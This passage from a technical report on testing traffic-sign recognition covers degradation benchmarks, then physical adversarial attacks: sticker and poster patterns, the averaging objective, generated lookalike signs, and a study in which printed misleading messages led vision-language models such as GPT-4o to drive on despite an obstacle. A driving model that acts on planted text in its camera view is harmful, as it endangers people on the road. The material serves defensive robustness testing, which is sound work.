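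Numbered severity levels can be misleading because they have no fixed unit. *RESBev* (2026), which tests systems that combine several camera views, darkens images by multiplying their brightness by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3 at levels 1, 2 and 3. Images are much darker at level 2 than at level 1, but level 3 looks almost the same as level 2. A graph of errors against these levels would suggest that the network's performance drops sharply and then holds up under further darkening, when the images have hardly darkened after level 2. Recording a physical quantity is better, such as the percentage of the sign's face that is covered, the sign's width in pixels or its measured retroreflectivity.

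Estimating severity by eye or with a network is less reliable. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained networks to sort signs into five levels of coverage, from 0% to 100%. The better of two networks put only 57% of the half-covered signs at the right level, and the 75% level was the hardest for every network. Such labels are good enough to find candidates for a test, but testers should measure the coverage before reporting results.

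Each degraded image needs a clean partner that shows the same type of sign at the same size and angle, and preferably the same physical sign. Suppose a network correctly reads 950 of 1,000 clean signs and 880 of their degraded partners, a drop of 7 percentage points. Comparing the pairs might show that it read 90 signs only when clean, 20 only when degraded, and 30 in neither condition. Testers can study the effect of the degradation in the 90 pairs, but the 30 signs that the network misread both times point to a weakness that cleaning the signs would not fix.

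The training and test images must also show different physical signs. A car driving past one sign can record dozens of nearly identical frames. If the tester divides these at random, the same sign, with the same scratch and the same hedge behind it, appears in both sets. Magnussen and colleagues point out that such similarity raises the measured accuracy. The tester should assign each physical sign to either training or testing and keep all its photographs together, including the clean and degraded versions. Splitting by road or town is safer still, since neighbouring signs often share a background, an installation date and a maintenance crew.

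### Severity curves

A severity curve plots the error rate against the strength of one condition. It shows where performance starts to fall and whether it falls gradually or suddenly. An average over all severity levels hides this, because its value depends mainly on how many easy images the tester included.

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) measured such curves for snow and rain. It used images from CURE-TSR (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), a dataset covering 14 types of sign and 12 difficult conditions, each at five levels of severity. One network, trained to withstand small computed disturbances, read 96.6% of signs correctly at level 2 of snow but fewer than 70% at level 5. Rain was harder, and a network trained only on clean images read 57.9% correctly at level 5.

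They also measured calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence scores. In the heaviest rain it exceeded 30 percentage points. If the network was overconfident in every group, as is usual with such errors, its average confidence was close to 90% while it was right 58% of the time, and a high confidence threshold would have let through many of the wrong answers. The network was very small and the images were only 32 pixels square, so the figures are weak evidence about a modern car, but testers can measure confidence along the same curve in any system that outputs it.

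Testers should also report results separately for each class of sign and include a table showing which classes the software confuses. A network could get 95% of all faded signs right and still fail on most faded stop signs if stop signs made up a small part of the test. Error rates for small classes need caution, because in a class of 20 signs one mistake changes the rate by five percentage points.

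### Real photographs and synthetic damage

For many years researchers mostly tested on signs in reasonable condition. The best-known collection, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) of 2011, has 43 types of sign, and by 2012 a neural network made half as many errors on it as people did. A good network now scores 99.9%, so GTSRB is nearly useless for comparing them. *Traffic Signs in the Wild* (2018) describes a 2017 student competition that used artificially degraded video, because existing collections contained few difficult conditions and software already read their signs very accurately.

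*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found a weakness that overall GTSRB scores did not show. It separated dark and bright photographs of the ten most common types of sign and tested whether classifiers could cope with a change from one to the other. Standard classifiers got only about 50% right. These were real photographs with no added damage, so a tester may be able to learn a lot just by sorting existing images by condition.

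Photographs of badly damaged signs are harder to find. Zhang and colleagues drove around Columbia, Missouri, and collected pictures of 647 undamaged signs but only 89 damaged ones. They added 317 from a public collection and created 300 more by artificially degrading pictures of undamaged signs. In *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification*, Mok, de Silva and colleagues (2026) reviewed the other collections and found that many show only close-ups of the sign face, or label each sign only as damaged or undamaged. Some consist mostly of altered copies of a smaller number of originals.

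Their own collection has 970 pairs of photographs from National Highways, the body that runs England's main roads. Each pair shows one sign undamaged and again at a later inspection, with labels for eight kinds of defect and one for no defect. These pairs are close to what a recognition test needs. But the photographs come from inspection records, so they don't reproduce a car camera's distance, speed or exposure, and the light may differ between the two visits. The collection is also uneven, with 184 signs whose face is detached or loose and only 20 with vandalism.

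Synthetic damage avoids the shortage because the tester can apply any amount of fading to any type of sign and keep an exactly matching clean copy. In one of the more careful methods, described in *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on more than 200 worn signs from the city of Karlsruhe to turn a simple map of faded and dirty areas into a realistic surface. They then placed the surface on a three-dimensional sign and simulated the lighting, lens, motion blur and sensor noise. They produced 105,500 images of 211 types of German sign and recorded the settings for each image.

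To compare these synthetic pictures with real photographs, Sielemann and colleagues trained one network on each collection and tested both networks on both, using the 43 sign types the collections share. The network trained on synthetic signs classified 98.3% of the real photographs correctly, compared with 99.9% for the network trained on real photographs. The network trained on real photographs classified 89.4% of the synthetic signs correctly. The accuracy figures alone can't show whether the synthetic signs are harder because they are more worn, which would make them a good test, or because they contain artificial features that confuse a network trained on photographs.

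Sielemann and colleagues accept that test images have to meet a much higher standard than training images. Training images only have to teach a model something useful, but a drop of 10 points on test images with synthetic fading should correspond to a known drop on real fading. In their images, each colour fades evenly across the whole sign, and the generator doesn't distinguish types of dirt. The simulation also has no retroreflection, so it can't show how a worn sign looks in headlamps.

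Tests in synthetic conditions can favour the wrong system. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE-Bench*, asked vision-language models (VLMs) questions about driving videos with artificial rain, snow, darkness and fog, and about videos filmed in the real conditions. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2 in all four artificial conditions and lost to it in all four real ones. The questions concerned traffic scenes in general, and the two sets used different videos, so the weather effects may not explain the whole reversal. Even so, choosing between two sign readers on synthetic results alone would be unwise. Synthetic damage is more useful for finding weaknesses in one system, which the tester can then check on fewer real signs.

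### Small signs in TS-1M

The largest recent test of sign classification uses mostly real photographs. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, combined published collections and other internet sources into TS-1M, a set of 1,267,558 images covering 454 types of sign. Nearly a quarter of the images are copies altered in angle, brightness, blur or noise. The researchers trained 19 networks on about a million of the images and tested them on the other 233,611.

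They also reported separate results for small crops, which are images of signs that measured less than 30 by 30 pixels before enlargement. In the earlier braking example, a stop sign was about 30 pixels wide at 61 metres, the distance a car needs to stop from 60 km/h on a slippery road. The table shows four of the networks. ResNet50 is an older standard design, and ConvNeXt is a more modern one. MAE learned from pictures with missing pieces before its training on signs, and CLIP is a VLM that matches images with written labels.

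| Network | Correct, all signs | Correct, small crops | Error rate | Relative rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92.6% | 87.7% | 7.4% to 12.3% | 66% |
| ConvNeXt | 94.3% | 90.9% | 5.7% to 9.1% | 59% |
| MAE | 91.6% | 83.3% | 8.4% to 16.7% | 99% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 93.1% | 4.7% to 6.9% | 47% |

ResNet50's accuracy is about 5 percentage points lower on the small crops than on the full test set, which raises its error rate by two-thirds. The true effect of size is probably larger, because the full test set includes the small crops. Comparing small crops with large ones would show a wider gap, although the two groups may also contain different types of sign.

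Overall accuracy understates the difficulty of recognising rare signs. With every sign type weighted equally, ResNet50 recognised only 77.7% of the small crops, ten points below its ordinary score. CLIP seems to lead partly because it recognises rare types better. On types with fewer than 40 test images each, it got 92.9% right, against 83.8% for ResNet50. Without training on signs, CLIP named only 6.6% of the signs correctly.

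TS-1M's results don't measure recognition of faded signs, because a small crop can show a sign in perfect condition. Zhao and colleagues also cut out each sign using the location supplied with the image, so the results don't measure whether a detector can find the sign. If a detector found 80% of distant signs and the classifier read 93% of those correctly, the complete system would correctly read only about 74% of distant signs. All the altered copies of an image stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, but the split is by image rather than by physical sign, so one frame of a sign could end up in training and another in test.

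A stricter test in the same paper reduces this last problem. For each of nine regional collections, Zhao and colleagues removed the collection and all other images from its region from the training data. For one worldwide collection, they removed only the collection itself. ResNet50 averaged 89.0% and CLIP 93.5%. These figures are a better guide to performance on unfamiliar roads than the headline accuracy, though they still cover only signs that someone has already located.

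### Partly covered signs and vision-language models

A VLM might cope better with a half-hidden sign than an ordinary classifier, because it can combine the visible fragment with general knowledge of signs. Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and newer models have since surpassed. They covered part of each of 30 UK signs with an opaque rectangle, either at a random position or extending up from the bottom edge. Four GPT-4o setups with different instructions described each image three times, and one of these setups divided the work between several copies of the model.

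GPT-4o also graded each answer against a written description of the sign. It gave a quality score from 0 to 10 and decided, strictly, whether the answer meant the same as the description. The table combines all four arrangements and both ways of covering the sign, with shares calculated from the published counts.

| Part of the sign visible | Answers | Scored above 7 | Scored above 7 and had the same meaning |
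|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 360 | 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 720 | 44% | 30% |
| 70% | 720 | 39% | 28% |
| 50% | 720 | 28% | 21% |
| 30% | 720 | 8% | 3% |
| 20% | 720 | 9% | 4% |
| 10% | 720 | 5% | 2% |

Neither share measures accuracy exactly, but both fall steeply as less of the sign is visible. The largest drop is between 50% and 30% visible, where good answers become rare. The slight recovery at 20% is probably chance, since the test used only 30 signs. The figures for fully visible signs are low partly because the arrangement with several copies of the model did much worse than the others, which lowers the combined result. The strict grading was also harsher than a human's. One of the researchers checked 49 answers by hand and accepted 17 that GPT-4o had rejected.

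Scores depended on which part of the sign was covered as well as how much. They fell more slowly when the rectangle rose from the bottom, because the text and symbols that distinguish one sign from another tend to be higher up. Testers who report that a sign was 50% covered should therefore also report which half.

Wrong answers could be persuasive, especially when most of the sign was hidden. When 30% or less of the sign was visible, more than half of the answers that scored above 7 failed the strict check, compared with 22% for uncovered signs. A tester who uses a VLM to grade another VLM should therefore have people check a sample of answers at every severity level, with the largest share from heavily covered signs.

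### Fog, low sun and obstruction on the approach

These tests all use single images. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks detection over a whole approach to a stop sign. The researchers, most of them at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran five general-purpose object detectors on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, in which the car drove towards the sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). The detectors passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and did not fall below 0.75 afterwards. The car needs roughly that distance to stop on a dry road (friction coefficient 0.75) with a one-second reaction time, using only the reaction and braking terms of the earlier braking formula.

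The main set of runs varied cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and the sun's direction, each at three levels, and combined them with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 approaches. Another 1,056 runs used more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction. Among the weather conditions, dense fog and a low setting for the sun's height caused the most trouble. The lowest setting in the main set put the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, so that part of the finding is about night, not glare from a low sun.

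Obstruction was at least as serious in the individual runs that Vassilev and colleagues describe. In clear daytime weather, a parked ambulance that partly hid the sign kept average confidence near zero at the stopping distance, and confidence passed 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. With the ambulance still there, confidence passed 0.75 at 11–12 metres both in heavy rain and in cloud, rain, fog and darkness together. In these runs the ambulance accounts for most of the delay, and the weather adds only a metre or two. The runs are selected examples, so they can't establish a general ranking.

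Confidence didn't always rise as the car got closer. At night in heavy rain, again with the ambulance, average confidence climbed to 0.68 at 16.55 metres and fell to 0.55 three metres later before passing 0.75. With a tree in front of the sign and extreme rain, fog and dusk, it passed 0.75 at 19.55 metres but dropped again, and didn't become steady until about 8 metres. A test that recorded only the first successful detection would have made this run look much better than it was.

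The pass mark is lenient in the rain. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a wet road with a friction of 0.25 raises the stopping distance to 50.7 metres, but they kept the dry-road figure of 25.55 metres for every simulated run. A detector that passes at 26 metres in heavy rain could still leave the car unable to stop in time. Averaging the scores of five detectors can also hide one detector's complete failure, since four scores of 0.94 and one of 0 give an average of 0.75. A carmaker that uses only one detector should apply the test to that detector's scores.

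Two drives in a real car give the simulations some support. A human drove the car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person standing in front of it. At 10 mph, the detectors' average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres from the sign. It then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph, it stayed near zero until the stopping distance of about 19 metres and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. With one drive at each speed, it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from speed and how much from the person's exact position.

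The faster drive also shows a limit of using several detectors to check one another. None of the five detected a sign, so there was no disagreement to act as a warning.

CARLA's images are not photorealistic, its weather effects are simplified, and its cameras stay sharp at speeds where a real camera would blur, so the exact distances are not reliable predictions for real roads. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten levels of each weather condition instead of three would require 400,000 approaches. Vassilev and colleagues suggest sampling combinations at random or searching near those that have already caused failures. The parked ambulance in clear weather would be a good starting point, because it delayed reliable detection until the car was 12 metres past the point where it needed to brake.

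## Testing recognition of altered and counterfeit signs

An altered sign is one whose face someone has changed with stickers, graffiti or a printed overlay, with or without intent to deceive. Most alterations are ordinary vandalism, but a few may carry an adversarial pattern, computed to make a neural network err. In a hiding attack, the pattern keeps the network from detecting a real sign. In an appearing attack, it makes the network detect a sign that isn't there, perhaps from a counterfeit on a billboard. A pattern can also make the network misclassify one real sign as another.

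Testing for these errors is much like testing on faded signs, except that the tester also has to find out whether a sticker's pattern caused the error or any sticker covering the same part of the sign would have caused it.

### Why a small change can do more than heavy fading

The calculation that adjusts a network's numbers during training can also show how each pixel value in an image affects the network's error. In a survey of the field, Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the simplest way to use this information:

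x′ = x + ε · sign(∇g(x)).

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and g measures the network's error. The gradient, ∇g(x), lists how quickly the error rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry, and ε is the size of the change. Every pixel value therefore moves by the same small amount, in the direction that increases the error.

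An invented example shows why this works so well. A sign image 30 pixels wide and 30 high has 2,700 colour values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the network classifies the sign as a 30 limit, with a raw score 2.0 higher than the score for "80", and that changing any one value by c shifts this gap by 0.03c. Changing every value by 0.03 in the harmful direction shifts the gap by 2,700 × 0.03 × 0.03 ≈ 2.4, so the network now classifies the sign as an 80 limit. If the same changes go in random directions, most cancel out and the gap typically shifts by only about 0.05. Random changes ten times as large would shift it by only about 0.5.

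Fading is closer to the random case. It changes many pixel values by a lot, but nobody chose those changes to fool the network. It isn't entirely random, and it still causes errors, because it removes colour that the network relies on. Training photographs also include some worn signs, so the network may have learned to tolerate wear.

Camera noise would probably hide changes of 3%, so physical patterns use stronger contrast on a smaller area. By the same arithmetic, changing a tenth of the values in the example by half their range would shift the gap by about 4.

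Networks do well on test photographs even though the images they get wrong are so close to ordinary pictures. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) describes the errors as "bubbles" or "tubes" running through the space of possible images. These regions take up so little of that space that an ordinary photograph almost never falls inside one, but they pass close to most photographs, so a deliberate search can find them. A network's good results on faded and dirty signs are therefore weak evidence about how it will handle patterns computed to fool it.

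### The general objective

A pattern on a real sign has to work in many different images, because the car's view of it keeps changing. In general form, the designer looks for the pattern δ that maximizes

E[L(f(t(x + mδ)), y)], with t drawn from T and ‖mδ‖ ≤ ε.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The image of the clean sign |
| δ | The pattern, as a change to each pixel value |
| m | A mask, equal to 1 where the pattern may go and 0 elsewhere |
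| t | One viewing condition, such as a certain distance, angle and light |
| T | The range of viewing conditions, and how often each occurs |
| f | The network |
| y | The correct answer |
| L | The loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from y |
| E | The average over the viewing conditions in T |
| ‖mδ‖ ≤ ε | The limit on the size of the pattern, by area, contrast or both |

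To make the network give one particular wrong answer, the designer replaces y with that answer and minimizes the average loss instead.

The average matters because a car sees the sign in many frames. Suppose a car classifies a sign at five distances and takes a majority vote. Pattern A causes an error 95% of the time at 20 metres and 5% of the time at the other four distances, an average of 23%. Pattern B causes an error 60% of the time at every distance. A designer who had only the 20-metre image would choose A. But if the errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong about 1% of the time with A and about 68% of the time with B.

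Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues named this averaging Expectation Over Transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They found that a pattern generally has to change the object more to work under a wider range of conditions, so one that works throughout a vehicle's approach is likely to be more conspicuous than one that works from a single position.

For a tester, T is as important as the pattern. A pattern computed only for daylight may fail to fool the network at night, and the tester would learn little from this about whether the network is safe at night. The average can also hide whether the errors come before or after the point where the car has to start braking.

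### Robust Physical Perturbations

A lot of later work on signs builds on a method called Robust Physical Perturbations. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues introduced it in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), which appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2018. Their objective has the same general form, with an added penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. They also used real photographs of signs taken from different distances and angles, because simulated changes of view can miss physical effects.

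The researchers built two small classifiers and had full access to both. One recognized 17 common types of American sign with 91% accuracy. The other was trained on the German benchmark, with American stop signs substituted for German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The researchers either covered a stop sign with a subtly altered poster or put black and white stickers on a real one, made to resemble graffiti or abstract art. In each case they tried to make the classifier identify the stop sign as a particular speed limit sign.

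The stationary test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 1.5 to 12 metres. For the moving test, researchers fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign from about 76 metres away at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. An altered image counted only if the classifier had correctly identified the clean sign under the same conditions. The table gives the share of images classified as the chosen speed limit.

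| Pattern | Classifier | Stationary | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | American | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | American | 66.7% | None reported |
| Abstract stickers | German benchmark | 80% | 87.5% |

The American classifier read the clean stop sign correctly from every position and in every frame. The graffiti-like stickers made it misread the sign except within about 3 metres, so they worked best at the distances that matter more to a driver.

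The individual scores are less impressive than the totals. With the abstract stickers, the American classifier's confidence in the speed-limit label was below 0.5 in four of the 15 stationary images. A system that required a confidence of at least 0.5 would have discarded those four answers.

The main limitation is that a person cropped each image neatly around the sign before the classifier received it. When the researchers used looser, partly random crops on the abstract stickers, the share of images misread as the chosen speed limit fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other. The classifiers still misclassified 90% and 100% of the images, respectively. A car has to find the sign itself, and this experiment didn't test that step. The only baseline was a clean sign, so the results also can't show how many errors plain stickers in the same places would have caused.

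### The dispute over moving vehicles

Shortly before the sticker results appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that such patterns posed little threat to cars. They reasoned that a pattern that works at one distance will usually fail at others, so a car that takes a majority vote over many frames will get the sign right.

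Researchers computed patterns for single images of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them. At 0.5 metres, the strongest pattern lowered an object detector's success rate from 65% on clean prints to 29%. At 1.5 metres, the rates were 28% for clean prints and 27% for altered ones. The researchers also fixed larger altered prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector rarely made a mistake. In one case, it mistook the sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest.

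The drive is better evidence than the A4 prints because the detector missed 72% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for a pattern to prevent. Distance didn't always weaken the patterns. One type, computed on a classifier, cut detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres.

The more serious weakness is that Lu and colleagues hadn't designed their patterns to work at several distances. Athalye and colleagues did so in their reply, 3D-printing a turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographing it 100 times from different viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in two. It labelled unaltered prints correctly every time. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also presents averaging over viewing conditions as the answer to the claim that physical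 attacks aren't feasible.

Lu and colleagues also objected that the turtle and the stickers had fooled classifiers, not detectors. In October 2017 they ran two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker researchers' photographs and videos. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that neatly cropping the images for a classifier removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are less exact, so the pattern appears in a different position each time. The detector also uses more pixels than the small classifiers did and can use the sign's surroundings.

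This objection was right about the stickers that existed at the time, but it soon failed as a general rule. That December, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported that they had themselves fooled both detectors, though only with large changes to the image. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled Faster R-CNN, with patterns that a person would probably notice.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) then adapted their own method. A detector can find the sign in any of its boxes, so the new objective reduced the highest stop-sign score across all boxes, averaged over random positions and rotations. They computed the patterns on a version of YOLO, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to measure transfer, which is how well a pattern works against a network it wasn't computed on. The table shows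 the share of frames in which each detector missed the stop sign.

| Pattern | Setting | YOLO | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster | Outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | Indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers | Outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

Transfer was weak outdoors, especially for the stickers. The true effect on Faster R-CNN may be even smaller, because with its strict threshold of 0.8 it would have missed some clean signs too. Eykholt and colleagues did not report a miss rate for a clean sign in the same settings.

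The videos also began only 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign. In the earlier braking example, a car at 30 km/h needed 22 metres to stop on a slippery road, so these results can't show whether a car would have detected the sign in time. The patterns failed in poor light, at sharp angles and from far away, when the camera could no longer resolve their details. Eykholt and colleagues left tests on moving vehicles and complete driving systems to later work.

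Such patterns can therefore exist, contrary to the objection, but the objection is still a good guide to testing. A test should cover the whole approach, starting before the braking point, and use a detector that finds the sign on its own.

### Generated images that networks read as signs

More recent work has tried to make patterns less obvious to people and more likely to transfer. The study that removed single features from stop signs, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, did so while developing an appearing attack called DiffSign. An image generator draws something like a logo or street art, and a detector's output guides it towards an image that the detector identifies as a chosen sign. Another term in the objective discourages obvious features such as the word on a stop sign.

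The researchers printed the images as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles. Averaged over all conditions, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames. It reported the false stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night, and the false 5 km/h limit in more than 96% of frames in each of the three.

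The images also worked well on detectors they were not designed for. The researchers had computed the false stop sign on one version of YOLO, and six other detectors reported it in 64% to 100% of frames on a sunny day, from straight ahead. An older method that adjusts single pixels did much worse when the researchers pasted its images into photographs. It succeeded 98.6% of the time on the network it was designed for, but at most 20.4% of the time on seven others. DiffSign averaged 82.7% over the same eight networks.

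Part of the reason may be that the generated images share real features with signs. The earlier feature test suggested that the software relies heavily on colour and shape, and different networks can learn the same shortcut. The detectors would then be partly failing to reject lookalikes. Testing a plain red octagon of the same size would help show whether the errors come from the computed pattern or from the resemblance to a sign. If detectors also report the octagon as a stop sign, an advertisement could cause the same error by accident.

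People were harder to fool than the detectors. Of 121 participants, 21% thought that a DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so "inconspicuous" overstates how well it blends in. The researchers also report success on two commercial cars, which is a different test from measuring a detector's output on single frames.

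### Patterns confined to the edge

In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) altered only a narrow ring along the sign's outline, covering less than a tenth of the image on average. Their optimisation objective includes penalties that keep the ring's colour and texture close to the sign's own. A driver can still read the number or symbol, so the alteration could stay in place longer before anyone reports it.

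Researchers tested four classifiers on 265 images of Chinese signs. When they had full access to each classifier, their highest attack success rates ranged from 80% to 92%. They then printed patterns computed on one classifier, GTSRB-CNN, and photographed them in daylight at 0.5 to 1.5 metres, from straight ahead and from 15 degrees to either side.

| Classifier | Success of the printed patterns |
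|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN, used to compute them | 78.3% |
| ResNet50 | 51.7% |
| ResNet18 | 46.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 43.3% |

All four classifiers read the clean prints correctly, so the rings caused the errors. But the test conditions were easy for an attacker. The signs were printed on A4 paper, so 1.5 metres is equivalent to about 4 metres from a full-sized sign. The pictures were taken with a high-resolution phone and then cropped around the sign. Even over this short range, the attack succeeded less often as distance increased. On a sign 30 pixels wide, the ring would be only a pixel or two across and would lose most of its detail.

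The comparison with clean prints also doesn't show why the rings worked. A wider ring was more successful, possibly because it had room for a stronger pattern or because it hid more of the sign's outline. Testing a plain ring of the same width and average colour would help separate these explanations. If the plain ring impaired recognition nearly as much, peeling edges and dirt around the rim would deserve more testing than computed rings.

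### Written text that misleads a vision-language model

A VLM can make a different kind of mistake by reading a sign correctly and then treating the words as a reason to act. This attack needs a persuasive message, whereas the patterns above disturb the network's recognition of shapes and colours. A system can therefore do well against computed stickers and still fail when tested with such messages.

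*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied this in DriveLM, a research system that reaches a driving decision by asking a VLM a series of questions about camera images. The VLMs used were GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 8B. Another language model proposed messages, and a search program chose among them and adjusted their appearance. The attacker could question the VLM and knew its instructions, but had no access to its internal workings.

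They added the chosen signs digitally to road photographs that the search had not used. They also tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle in a corridor, where a second vehicle blocked the way and the right decision was to stop. The table shows how often each VLM made the decision the attacker wanted.

| Test | Model | No sign | Misleading sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road photographs | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
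| Road photographs | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17% | 54% |
| Small vehicle, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4% | 93% |
| Small vehicle, sign to one side | InternVL | 17% | 42% |

Tests need a baseline without the sign because a model may give the dangerous answer anyway. InternVL did so in a third of the road photographs, so the sign accounts for about 18 points of its 51% rate with the sign. GPT-4o was more reliable than InternVL without the sign, but the sign misled it far more often. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading ability. In one case, GPT-4o's response mentioned a possible collision but still cited the sign as an indication that it was safe to move.

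The researchers removed the sign altogether in the "no sign" condition, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the message and how much from the presence of a large, unusual board. A board of the same size with irrelevant words would separate the two, and a blank board would show whether text matters at all. There is some evidence that the message matters. Messages in plain lettering worked 66% of the time for GPT-4o on the road photographs when the attacker wanted the car to go ahead, and adjusting their appearance raised this to 84%.

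These tests differ greatly from driving a production car. The small-vehicle rates count the model's commands in response to photographs from the vehicle's camera, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, quotes Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, as saying that the attack would matter only if a car relied solely on such a model for sensing and control. Mobileye has an obvious interest in saying so, but an unnamed source at a self-driving company also told Ismail that no production car was yet controlled solely by a VLM. The risk will depend on how much control carmakers give these models.

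The test set should include both genuine and misleading written instructions, and the tester should count errors on both. Otherwise a system could score well by ignoring all text, including the signs road workers hold up, which a car has to obey.

### Choosing the controls

A computed pattern is rarely the easiest way to keep a car from recognizing a sign. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down with much less expertise, and that a car has to cope with missing signs anyway. An error rate for computed patterns is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate for simpler damage to the same sign.

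Four versions of the sign answer most of the questions. The results here are invented, for 200 approaches with each version.

| Version of the sign | Approaches with an error | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 (2%) | The system's ordinary error rate |
| Random stickers of equal size | 18 (9%) | With clean: the harm from covering that much of the sign |
| Ordinary graffiti | 28 (14%) | With clean: the harm to expect from common vandalism |
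| Optimized pattern | 122 (61%) | With random stickers: the harm from the pattern itself |

Here the computed design raises the error rate 52 percentage points above the rate for random stickers. If the random stickers had caused errors in 58% of approaches, the design would have added only three points. The tester would then have found that the system can't cope with partly covered signs, a more common problem that needs a different fix. Comparing the computed design with graffiti shows how many more errors an attacker can cause than a vandal who knows nothing about neural networks.

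The random stickers should match the optimized ones in area, brightness, contrast and surface finish. Testers can make them by cutting the optimized pattern into small pieces and shuffling them, which keeps the colours but destroys the design. A plain sticker isn't automatically a harmless control, because *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) studied plain black and white stickers that work as attacks on many different signs. The tester needs many random stickers in varied positions, because a single one might happen to cover an important spot or miss them all. A second set, placed exactly where the optimized pattern goes, would separate the effect of position from the effect of the print.

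Graffiti needs similar variety, preferably copied from photographs of real signs on the roads where the system will operate. *ShapeShifter* shows stop signs with graffiti, stickers or natural obstructions that a detector misread but a person almost certainly would not. These examples are hand-picked, so they show that the errors happen but not how often.

All four versions should be tested on the same approaches, with the same distances, angles and light. Eykholt and colleagues count only the views in which the system recognizes the clean sign, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the alteration. The tester should also report how many views this rule excludes, since a system that often fails on clean signs could otherwise appear robust. Repeating each view also helps because, in Lu and colleagues' experience, a detector's ordinary errors vary from one image to the next in the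 same setting, while the effects of an adversarial pattern are consistent.

If the optimized pattern produces a low error rate, the pattern itself may be poor. The tester should first confirm that the printed version fools the network it was computed on, through the same camera and at the same distances. If it does, and the system under test still reads the sign correctly, the pattern has failed to transfer. A pattern computed on the system's own network could still succeed, as the gap between 78% and about 47% in Ji and colleagues' trials suggests.

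## Measuring sign failures in the whole vehicle

The effect of a 50% frame-level error rate depends on which frames the detector misses. If misses and detections of a stop sign alternate throughout the approach, the car will probably respond normally. If the detector misses the sign in every frame until the last 10 metres, the car may be unable to stop in time.

The order of the errors matters because the rest of the software acts on a history of detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more in a row lead to a crash. The same number of misses scattered over several hundred frames might do no harm.

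Many errors also involve objects that barely affect the car. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored missed and false objects by the braking, steering or loss of speed they would cause. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. They see these scores as a way to find errors worth investigating, and still recommend testing how the vehicle responds.

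The natural unit of a vehicle-level sign test is one approach to one sign. The tester records what the car displays or does when the driver or the car has to react.

### Four cars and 30 combinations

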